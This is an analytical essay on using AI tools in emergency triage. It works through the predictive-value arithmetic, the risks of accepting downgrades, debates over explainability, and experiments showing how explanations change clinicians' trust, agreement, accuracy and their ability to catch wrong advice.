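Suppose 2% of emergency department patients are critically ill, and a tool flags patients by recommending level 1 or 2. It flags 80% of critical patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Of 1,000 patients, 20 are critical, and the tool flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the other 980.

| | Critical | Not critical | Total |
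|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

So 16 of the 114 flags are right, or 14%. This share is the positive predictive value, and it follows from the other three figures:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{prevalence}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{prevalence})}=\frac{0.80\times0.02}{0.80\times0.02+0.10\times0.98}\approx0.14$$

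The tool is right for 898 patients in 1,000, but a program that never flagged anybody would be right for 980. A reliability standard based on overall accuracy would therefore rank that useless program above the tool. The nurse needs to know separately how often the tool is right when it flags a patient and how often it is right when it doesn't.

A flag that is right one time in seven is still useful, because it raises the chance that the patient is critical from 2% to 14%. That is a good reason to look at her again. Without a flag, the chance falls to 4 in 886, or about 1 in 220. This is reassuring for one patient, but in a department that sees 1,000 patients in a few days, the AI would fail to flag four critical patients in that time.

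The share of a tool's flags that are right depends on how many of the patients it assesses are critical. If 10% were critical, as might happen in a unit that receives mostly ambulance arrivals, 47% of flags would be right. If only 0.5% were, as might happen in a general practice, 4% would be right. A hospital that takes the predictive value from a vendor's brochure may be using a figure from a much sicker population than its own.

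### Upgrades and downgrades

Accepting the tool's recommendation changes the nurse's decision only when she would have judged differently. To extend the example, suppose that without the tool she would have given level 1 or 2 to 14 of the 20 critical patients and to 240 of the other 980. Suppose also that the tool flags 12 of those 14 and 40 of those 240. Her judgement and the tool's recommendation would then differ for 264 patients.

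| Disagreement | Critical | Not critical | Effect of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags a patient the nurse would not | 4 | 58 | Upgrade |
| The nurse would prioritise a patient the tool does not flag | 2 | 200 | Downgrade |

If she accepts every upgrade, she catches four critical patients she would have missed but gives 58 others priority they didn't need. Only 6% of these flags are right, less than half the overall rate, because this count excludes the patients who look ill to everybody. If she accepts every downgrade, she frees 200 priority places but sends two critical patients she had spotted back to the waiting room.

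In this invented example, accepting upgrades catches one more critical patient for about every 15 unnecessary upgrades, and accepting downgrades frees 100 priority places for each critical patient missed. A department that considers missing a critical patient 50 times as bad as giving a patient unnecessary priority should, on average, accept both kinds of recommendation, so arithmetic alone doesn't rule out downgrades. A department that puts the figure at 150 should accept only the upgrades.

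However, a doctor soon sees a patient whom the nurse wrongly upgraded and can correct the mistake, while a wrongly downgraded patient waits where fewer people are watching her. The nurse also usually has a reason for choosing the higher level, such as grey, sweating skin or a daughter who insists that her mother has never been like this. The 1% chance that a downgraded patient is critical is an average over all 202 such patients, so it doesn't apply to a patient about whom the nurse has information that the tool lacks.

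A flag from a tool with a decent record is enough reason for a nurse to accept an upgrade, since she is agreeing that the patient may be sicker than they look. Before she accepts a downgrade, which means setting aside a concern, she needs to know whether the tool's inputs included the information that worried her.

### Contesting a recommendation and answering for it

Some writers on medical AI hold that a clinician must be able to contest a recommendation. If a colleague suggested level 3 for a pale patient with a pulse of 85, a nurse who thought the case more urgent might ask whether he had noticed that the patient takes a beta-blocker. These drugs slow the heart, so an ordinary pulse can hide a serious bleed. If a triage tool displays its inputs, she can check whether they include the medication list. If the list is missing, she has a good reason to keep her more urgent rating. If it is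 included, her reason is weaker, though the model may still have used it poorly. She can check this without an explanation of how the model combined its inputs.

A defender of reliability can reply that this encourages clinicians to reject good advice. If the tool is right more often than the nurse when they disagree, she should defer to it whether or not she understands its reasoning. That reply would be strong if hospitals had figures on how often each is right when they disagree, but sensitivity, specificity and the AUC all describe the tool working alone. As the example shows, a tool's record in disagreements can be much worse than its overall record.

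Other critics say that clinicians can't answer for a decision they don't understand. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, which few of them could explain, because they understand enough to stay in control. The comparison only partly fits triage, because a radiologist interprets the scanner's image, whereas a triage tool produces the conclusion itself. Still, Durán and Jongsma seem right that the clinician has to explain the recommendation's implications and her reasons for following it more than how the algorithm works. Gerdes (2024) takes a similar middle position in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*. She wants practical explanations, not necessarily exhaustive ones, that help doctor and patient decide together, combined with thorough validation in real clinical settings.

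*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. This distinction depends heavily on the person who signs off, because a tool is effectively autonomous if a nurse accepts whatever the screen shows.

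### Whether an explanation can justify one decision

Even if clinicians would benefit from an explanation, current methods may be unable to provide a good one. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that these methods can support a decision about an individual patient and urge rigorous validation instead. The faithfulness tests in the previous section mostly support their view. A nurse wondering whether to drop her own concern may be worse off with an unfaithful rationale than with none, because it gives her a reason that played no part in the recommendation. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. This use is more promising because an auditor has plenty of time and can compare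 thousands of cases.

Hatherley and colleagues answer that critics hold software to a standard that people don't meet. Experts often give reasons for a judgement that don't match how they reached it, and their colleagues rely on those reasons anyway. Scientists also find idealised models useful even though they are strictly false. In their view, an explanation helps if it lets a doctor predict how the output would change with the inputs, because she can then judge how much weight to give the output.

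This standard is useful because a hospital can test explanations against it, and some would fail. In the case of the slipped finger probe, SHAP values led the nurse to predict the wrong level, while a counterfactual would have given her the right one. The comparison with human experts is also incomplete, because a colleague can answer a follow-up question and a nurse learns over the years whose reasons to trust.

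Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, rather than black boxes that are either trusted or explained. Her best-known argument is that an explanation that matched the black box completely could replace it, while one that didn't would be wrong somewhere. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model, and doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

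The dilemma works only against explanations that claim to summarise a whole model. A narrower explanation, such as "With a saturation of 97%, the level would be 3", can be exactly true of an opaque model without being able to replace it. Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on readable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. The Mayo Clinic comparison gives their objection only modest support, because the opaque model beat a readable one that the researchers had done little to tune.

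Rudin's advice is most useful when the hospital is choosing a tool, because a committee has time to read a points score line by line and can find another misleading rule like the one about asthma. A nurse with only a few seconds can't do that, so even with a readable tool she still needs to know how often its flags are right and what information it lacks.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, criticize both demanding an explanation of every decision and relying on accuracy alone. They propose "institutional explanations", which cover the design decisions behind a system, how its makers tried to avoid bias, and how they worked with the clinicians who would use it. Hatherley and colleagues would combine these with computed explanations and information on the system's strengths, weaknesses and known problem cases. Staff could learn most of this once, in training,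 which suits triage better than material they have to read while a patient waits. This approach relies on the vendor to report its own shortcomings.

### What clinicians ask for

In interviews and surveys, clinicians usually say they want reasons for an AI's output. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of health professionals' views, 17 of them qualitative and 18 from high-income countries. The professionals mostly asked for explanations of individual outputs, such as which features counted most, and often mentioned heat maps. They also wanted easy-to-use tools that fit their workflow and work with the electronic record. The review can't show how much explanations matter compared with accuracy, because it included only studies of explainability or of how well tools fit into clinical work. The professionals also favoured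 the kinds of explanation that do badly in tests of faithfulness.

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units by video in 2024, for 45 to 60 minutes each. None of the 14 had used an AI-driven decision tool at work, and three still charted observations on paper. The interviewers asked the participants about trust, then showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, when a patient will trigger the hospital's early-warning score.

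The participants saw two patients, each with two lists of the three main factors behind the alert, calculated by different explanation methods. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had set off the alert at the top of its list, while the second left it out. For the other patient, both methods listed the sign that had set off the alert but ranked it differently.

These conflicts didn't trouble the participants much, as long as the alert itself was accurate. Three said that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation’s not that great" and then work out what was wrong with the patient. However, three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and one senior doctor said that out-of-context information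 might make him less certain.

Their tolerance makes sense because an early warning, like an upgrade, prompts staff to examine a patient, and the examination matters more than the listed reason. This tolerance may not extend to downgrades, where a wrong reason could lead a nurse to stop checking the patient. The researchers also chose only cases in which the alert was correct. Ward staff don't know in advance whether an alert is correct, and a strange explanation may be one of the few hints that it is wrong.

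Twelve of the 14 said they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method's list because "it fits with my ground truth". This is natural, but agreement is a poor test of an explanation. A rationale that matches the clinician's view may not reflect how the tool reached its recommendation, and the most valuable recommendation is sometimes one that differs from the clinician's view.

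Ten participants wanted the design to include information they could act on, such as the trend in a vital sign instead of a single reading, and nine wanted the patient's history included. Seven asked for short, simple, optional explanations, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased. These figures count the people who raised a point in open conversation, so others may well have agreed. Several participants thought that junior staff and complicated cases need explanations most. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust at first and matter less as clinicians learn from experience how accurate the tool is.

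Nurses who use triage AI daily care about its reasons too, and about what happens to them if they disagree with it. In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments that were piloting the same triage system. They invited all 196 eligible nurses in summer 2025 and analysed 162 replies, all from nurses who had used the system for at least three months. The nurses rated statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers calculated how strongly different views were associated with a favourable attitude to the system.

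The coefficient was 0.483 for fit with the task, 0.401 for psychological safety (feeling able to question, override or report the system without fear of blame) and 0.385 for perceived explainability. A coefficient of 0.385 means that nurses who rated the system's explainability one standard deviation higher had attitude scores 0.385 standard deviations higher on average, if their other two ratings were the same. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the three could easily be chance. Feeling free to challenge the system seems to matter about as much to nurses' opinion of it as finding it explainable.

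Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, heard similar concerns in face-to-face interviews with 18 emergency nurses at two Shanghai hospitals in late 2025. Ten had used a triage system. One nurse said the main obstacle to trust was that "we do not know what its judgment logic is". Another asked who would be responsible if she followed the system's prompts and a patient's treatment came too late. Those who had used a system said they could change the triage level it assigned when it conflicted with their experience, but they had no clear rule on how far this authority went. One nurse also complained that so many windows popped up during data entry that five or six patients were queuing by the time she finished.

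A Romanian-led survey gives some reason to doubt that clinicians are the ones demanding explanations. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (2026) surveyed 151 people, 82 with a medical background and 69 with a technical one, and grouped them as cautious, enthusiastic or balanced by their general attitude to AI. The 62 medical respondents in the enthusiastic and balanced groups worried little about a lack of explainability, while the technical respondents worried more. Medical respondents in the balanced group had few concerns apart from liability and accountability for errors.

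This is weak evidence about triage staff. The researchers recruited through professional networks and asked respondents to pass the survey on. Of the 82 medical respondents, 50 were students, and only 21 were graduates working in emergency medicine. People who have never had to defend a triage decision may not yet know what they would want explained. The engineers may also have worried more because they know how such models fail.

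None of these studies can show that the information clinicians ask for would improve their decisions. The Shanghai survey measured whether nurses found the system's reasons understandable, but a fluent rationale could score well even if it misrepresented how the system reached its recommendation. The survey also measured nurses' intention to use the system, and a nurse who planned to accept every recommendation would have scored as high as one who planned to check each of them. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes an earlier study in which clinicians rated AI advice on treating sepsis as more useful when it came with an explanation, but those ratings don't show that the explanations improved treatment decisions. Clinicians' reports of their trust often differ from what they do. Their accounts are better evidence about working conditions they know at first hand, such as how much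 they have time to read and whether they feel free to override the system.

### What to know beforehand and at the moment of decision

The arguments and the interviews together suggest that a clinician needs to learn most of what matters before the shift starts. About the tool, she should know:

- **What it predicts and for which use somebody has tested it.** The asthma rule was accurate about deaths under usual care and dangerous as a guide to who could wait.
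- **How often its flags are right in this department, and how many critical patients it leaves unflagged.** In the example these figures were 14% and 4 in 886, and both change with the local patients.
- **Which patients it serves badly.** She can't see bias in a single case, as the frequent-visitor experiment showed.
- **Which information it never receives.** Without this, she can't tell whether a disagreement comes from something only she has noticed.
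- **How far her authority to override it goes, and that using it in good faith won't bring blame.** The Shanghai nurses lacked a clear rule on the first, and the survey linked the second to their attitude to the system.

About the patient in front of her, she needs to know:

- **Whether the recommendation raises or lowers her own level.** She has to form her own view first, and she should ask for more before she accepts a downgrade.
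- **The predicted risk, its uncertainty and the limit that turns it into a level.** The hospital chooses the limit, and six of the Australian clinicians asked about certainty or bias.
- **The values that the tool used for this patient, including any that are missing.** A slipped probe or an absent medication list can be enough to reject the recommendation.
- **At most a few reasons, which she treats as prompts to check the patient.** Half of the Australian clinicians wanted explanations short, simple and optional, and the doubts of Ghassemi and colleagues are a good reason not to treat them as proof.

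## Experiments on showing clinicians an explanation

Clinicians say they want an AI to give reasons, but explanations may not improve their decisions. Researchers can test this by giving clinicians the same recommendation with and without an explanation and comparing what they do. In some experiments explanations changed nothing, in others they made clinicians follow the advice more closely, and in a few they improved diagnoses. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured and in whether the advice was ever wrong.

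### The same advice with and without reasons

The experiment closest to triage took place in Vienna in 2021 and 2022. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 anaesthesia and intensive care doctors had four hours to assess the paper records of 59 real patients who had been critically ill on a ward. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw an AI system's estimate, and then estimated again. The doctor also chose between intensive care and palliative care, assuming that the pandemic had made beds scarce. This is a harsher kind of triage than sorting patients at an emergency department's front desk, but both require quick judgements about who comes first.

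The participants believed they were working with two independent AI systems, only one of which came with explanations. Both systems actually displayed the same estimate, taken from an existing points score for Covid-19 patients. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the screen also showed a graphic of the factors that had supposedly influenced the estimate most.

Laxar and colleagues measured the effect as weight on advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the doctor then covers:

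$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{second estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{advice}}$$

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's chance of survival at 60%, sees the system's estimate of 40%, and revises hers to 53%. She has moved 7 of the 20 points between the two estimates, so her weight on advice is 0.35. The weight would be 0 if she stayed at 60% and 1 if she adopted the system's 40%.

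The median weight was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine (p = 0.115). The researchers planned the study to detect a difference of 0.2, so a large effect is unlikely, but a small one in either direction is possible.

These medians combine two different responses to the advice. In 30% of ratings the doctor didn't move toward it at all, and in the rest the median weight was 0.5, which is exactly halfway. A doctor who ignores the advice or moves halfway toward it has little use for the reasons behind it, which may partly explain why the reasons had no visible effect.

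The typical shift was only 4 percentage points, but that could matter for a borderline patient. Under the researchers' model of the admission decisions, a patient with an estimated survival of about 51% had an even chance of getting an intensive care bed. A survival estimate 4 points higher would raise that chance to roughly 64%.

In February 2023, months after the sessions, the researchers asked the doctors how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system with explanations and 4 to the one without, though memory may have exaggerated the gap. In their estimates, the doctors had followed the advice no more closely when it came with an explanation. Doctors who reported more trust in the software overall did tend to give its advice more weight.

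The graphic mixed real and fictional factors, and the researchers generated all its values at random. It therefore contained no information about why a patient had received a particular estimate, so the experiment can't show whether a good explanation would have helped. Some doctors questioned the factors shown, and if that made them discount the advice, they were responding sensibly to a bad explanation. The trust that doctors recalled is more worrying, because an uninformative explanation apparently produced it.

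The doctors also misjudged what influenced their decisions. They rated medical scores among the least important influences, at 3.8 out of 10, and the AI at 5.7, although the AI was a relabeled medical score.

### More weight is not always better

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), a later experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*, found a large effect. In sets of six written cases, 63 surgeons and physicians decided on blood products for patients awaiting surgery, both before and after seeing the tool's output. The output was the result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. The researchers balanced the order of these versions so that practice or fatigue would not favour one of them.

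Emergency department clinicians had an average weight on advice of 0.43 with the result only, 0.69 with SHAP values and 0.83 with the interpretation added. In the medical departments, the figures were 0.53, 0.64 and 0.79. In the surgical departments, the average rose less, from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance. Senior faculty were the most sceptical group at first, at 0.34, but ended at 0.73, level with the residents. The subgroup figures are imprecise because the 63 participants were split into several groups, but the overall increase is clear.

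The clinical interpretation may have worked because it was more informative than the numbers, or just because it was easier to read. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) supports the second possibility. Medical students and members of the public understood an explanation based on removing one input at a time better than one based on SHAP values, and trusted it more. But this advantage largely disappeared when both were shown in the same format, and remained only when the removal method appeared as text and SHAP as a chart. A preference for text over charts may therefore explain the result more than the choice of method does.

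The blood-product study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability. None of these shows whether the clinicians' decisions got better, and a higher weight on advice is an improvement only when the advice is closer to the truth than the clinician's own first answer. If w is the weight on advice, then:

$$\text{final error}=(1-w)\times\text{clinician's first error}+w\times\text{error in the advice}$$

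Suppose a doctor would order 2 units of red cells and the tool recommends 4. If she gives the recommendation a weight of 0.43, she orders about 2.9 units, and at 0.83 she orders about 3.7. The higher weight cuts the shortfall from 1.1 units to 0.3 if the patient needs 4 units, but nearly doubles the excess, from 0.9 units to 1.7, if the patient needs 2.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much weight advice deserves. If the doctor's errors and the tool's are unrelated and neither tends to guess high or low, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

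$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_{\text{doctor}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{doctor}}^2+\sigma_{\text{tool}}^2}$$

where each σ² is the average squared error of the doctor or the tool. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, so the common habit of splitting the difference is better than it sounds. A weight of 0.83 would suit a tool whose average squared error is a fifth of the doctor's. That is possible for some tools and some doctors, but an explanation doesn't make the tool more accurate. If emergency clinicians gave the right weight after reading the interpretation, they had been giving the same advice far too little before. If 0.43 was right, the interpretation made them overconfident in the tool.

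Giving all advice the same weight is crude, even if that weight is the best one possible. Ideally, clinicians would shift their judgment a lot toward advice that is right and hardly at all toward advice that is wrong. An average weight of 0.5 doesn't show whether they can do this, so an experiment has to include wrong advice and report those results separately.

### Right and wrong advice, counted separately

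Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with lay people and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The 623 lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Each participant saw one of four displays: the prediction with its confidence level, or the same prediction with a heat map, similar past images, or a paragraph of reasons from a language model. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

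| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a language model's paragraph | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that improved people's accuracy most when the AI was right also reduced it most when the AI was wrong. On average, the paragraph display still helped most. Five of every six predictions were right, so the gain was about 13.4 × 5/6 − 21.1 × 1/6, or 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. Someone who saw only overall accuracy would therefore have chosen the display that misled people most. The average gain also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had been right only 60% of the time and people had reacted the same way, the paragraph display would have made them slightly less accurate than they were with no AI.

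The language model, a version of GPT-4, wrote reasons for whatever another model had predicted. When that model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, the paragraph described the mole's uneven shape as a sign of cancer, which sounded plausible to someone with no medical training. When the AI was right, people also gained more from these paragraphs than from heat maps or similar images that dermatologists had rated just as poor. This suggests that their confidence came more from the prose than from the content.

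The 153 primary care doctors had a harder task: naming the skin condition from a photograph, without a history or an examination. They could list three possibilities. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the AI, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted its errors by relying on their own training.

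The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. Nearly nine in ten of the doctors' unaided first choices were wrong, so bad advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A doctor who first wrote "contact dermatitis" and then switched to the AI's mistaken "Lyme disease" would have scored zero both times. Steady accuracy therefore doesn't prove that doctors rejected the wrong advice. The results from 320 medical students who did the same task are better evidence that expertise matters, because a larger share of them than of the doctors got cases right only when the AI did.

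The doctors' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 with the language model's paragraph. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. That is true of the averages, but the difference could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points worse with the paragraph to 4.4 points better. Doctors who saw the paragraph did have a better sense of when they were right. Their confidence had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy, compared with 0.08 when they had no AI, which is useful because a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague.

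### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit from one type of explanation. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short history and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

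The group that saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the control group, 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only the diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than the group that saw the list. The researchers also counted how often a radiologist's answer matched the AI's. The ranges below cover both cases with correct explanations and cases with faulty ones.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
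|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first choice) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The list of five diagnoses did badly. When the first diagnosis was wrong, most radiologists gave the same wrong answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options create an illusion of completeness, so people stop looking for a sixth. This matters for triage because a list of possible diagnoses looks like the more cautious format.

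They credit the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists being able to check the steps and catch errors. That is a plausible explanation for its advantage over the list, but not over the diagnosis alone, because radiologists matched wrong answers about as often with the reasoning as without it. The advantage over the diagnosis alone came from radiologists accepting right diagnoses more consistently. When the diagnosis was right but the reasoning was faulty, 94% of their answers still matched the AI's. Radiologists checking each step closely would probably have hesitated more.

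Part of the benefit may also have come from better advice. GPT-4 diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when asked to reason in steps, compared with 15 when asked only for a diagnosis. One extra case in 20 is 5 percentage points, so it could account for up to 5 of the 7.2. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. It disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this also removed cases in which the advice may have made the most difference. GPT-4 alone still outscored every group of radiologists.

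### Why the two experiments differ

The results from dermatology and radiology conflict less than they seem to, because a true benefit of two or three points would be compatible with both. For doctors, Xu's comparison is compatible with a benefit of up to 4.4 points from the language model's paragraph over the prediction alone. The 95% interval for Spitzer's comparison of step-by-step reasoning with the bare diagnosis runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

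If the difference is real, the tasks could explain it. The radiologists were working in their own field, averaged 13.6 years of medical experience, and had a written history. They could compare a step such as "numerous masses in the liver" with the case. The primary care doctors averaged six years in practice and had a photograph from outside their specialty, so they had much less to check the paragraph against.

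The explanations were also produced differently. In the radiology study, GPT-4 generated the diagnosis and the reasoning together, whereas in the dermatology study it defended another model's prediction. Such a defence will tend to sound convincing whether or not the prediction is right. The AI's error rate explains less of the difference between the studies, because primary care doctors received wrong advice in about 21% of cases and radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning received it in 20%. But changing the format in the radiology study also changed the predictions, while the dermatology study used the same predictions in every display.

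Other experiments with specialists suggest that an explanation adds little to a good prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a heat map added to the prediction, though this last increase could be due to chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

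Dermatologists gained somewhat more from explanations designed to resemble their own reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reported gains in both trust and confidence. In a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), average accuracy rose from 79.9% with the plain AI to 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22, so a hospital that adopted such a display would probably make some of its staff less accurate.

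A small sleep medicine study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), reported a much larger benefit. Eight professionals marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings. When they used the AI to review their own marks, a transparent version improved their detection of individual awakenings by about 30% more than an opaque one. The transparent version showed confidence scores and the decision threshold as well as the signals that influenced the AI, so the benefit may not have come from seeing those signals. The study also judged answers by the same standard used to train the AI, which favours people who follow the AI.

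### When the model is biased

A biased model makes the same mistake about a whole group of patients. Supporters of explanations hope that they will help clinicians notice when a model is relying on the wrong thing. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' sudden breathing failure (pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease) from written cases with chest X-rays. Some clinicians saw advice from a reasonable model, and others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map as an explanation.

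The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The reasonable model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps therefore recovered about two points of the loss, an amount that chance could explain. This was a favourable test of explanations, because the biased model's heat maps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. A clinician who questioned why those areas were highlighted could have caught the bias. Bias would be harder to catch in a triage model that moves frequent visitors back in the queue, since its rationale may leave out the frequent-visitor label.

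Explanations can also make wrong advice more harmful. In an earlier experiment on antidepressants, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), five experts identified the best and worst drug for each invented patient, and prescribers saw one of the two presented as the tool's recommendation. Wrong recommendations lowered prescribers' accuracy when they came with brief, easily understood explanations. This is a concern for triage, where explanations have to be brief and easily understood.

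Later reviews haven't contradicted these findings. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review from February 2026, lists the harm from incorrect advice as one of its most robust findings. Clinicians often couldn't reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Explanations often increased their trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as intended, but occasionally led clinicians to accept wrong advice.

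*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from June 2026, cites a more encouraging experiment, in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review covers 11 studies in which clinicians' trust broadly matched the AI's competence. In three of them, clinicians still sometimes relied on the AI too much or used it to confirm what they already thought, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short, as it nearly always is at triage.

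### Where attention goes

An explanation can change how clinicians work even if it doesn't change what they decide. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, used eye-tracking glasses to study this. The 16 participants worked at a German hospital. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts, and four were nurses. A prototype suggested six changes to a month's shift plan, such as giving somebody a day off when too many staff were due to work. Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions that came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six that came without one.

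With explanations, the median share of looking time spent on the advice and its reasons rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence was also almost the same.

The first change is unsurprising because more text takes longer to read. The second matters more because the plan contained the information people needed to check the advice. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations reduced the need for that checking. This saved effort if the reasons were sound, but otherwise it meant participants checked less when they needed to check. We can't tell which happened from the number of accepted suggestions, because it includes both good and bad ones.

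Shift planning is calmer than triage, and a sample of 16 is small. But a nurse at the front desk has even less attention to spare, and what she needs to examine is the patient rather than a shift plan. A line such as "raised by: breathing rate" directs her attention well if it leads her to count the patient's breaths again, but does harm if she reads it instead of looking at the patient, even when the recommended level is right.

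The same study also found that participants had trouble reading a display of uncertainty, a feature some clinicians ask for. The prototype showed forecast staffing needs as a line with a shaded band that widened as the forecast became less certain. A note explained this, but participants were poor at picking out the most and least certain days. On a measure where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.38 for the most certain days and 0.31 for the least certain. Their confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 when the band was present. Lower confidence would be appropriate if people understood why the forecast was uncertain, but most apparently didn't. Rollwagen and colleagues cite an experiment on skin cancer screening in which people relied on the AI more appropriately when it expressed uncertainty as a frequency. For the breathless woman, that would be "about 9 in 100 patients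 like this need critical care".

### Trust, agreement, accuracy and detection

These experiments measure four outcomes that people often treat as one, although an explanation can improve three of them and worsen the other. Trust is how clinicians say they feel about the tool. Agreement is how often, or how far, they follow its advice. Accuracy is how often their final decisions are right. Detection is how often they reject the advice when it is wrong.

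Suppose a nurse receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 64 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Suppose also that whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation, she assigns the correct triage level herself.

| Outcome | Without explanations | With explanations |
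|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Agreement | 72 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 76 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Detection of wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

With the explanations, six more patients in every 100 get the correct level, which might justify introducing them. But the nurse also catches only half as many of the tool's mistakes, which the first three rows don't show. If she had accepted every recommendation, 80 patients would have got the correct level, so most of the improvement comes from her overriding fewer correct recommendations. Whether the change is worthwhile also depends on which mistakes she stops catching. If those mistakes are under-triaged patients, and the 12 extra correct recommendations she accepts mostly prevent over-triage, the department has become more dangerous even though its triage is more accurate.

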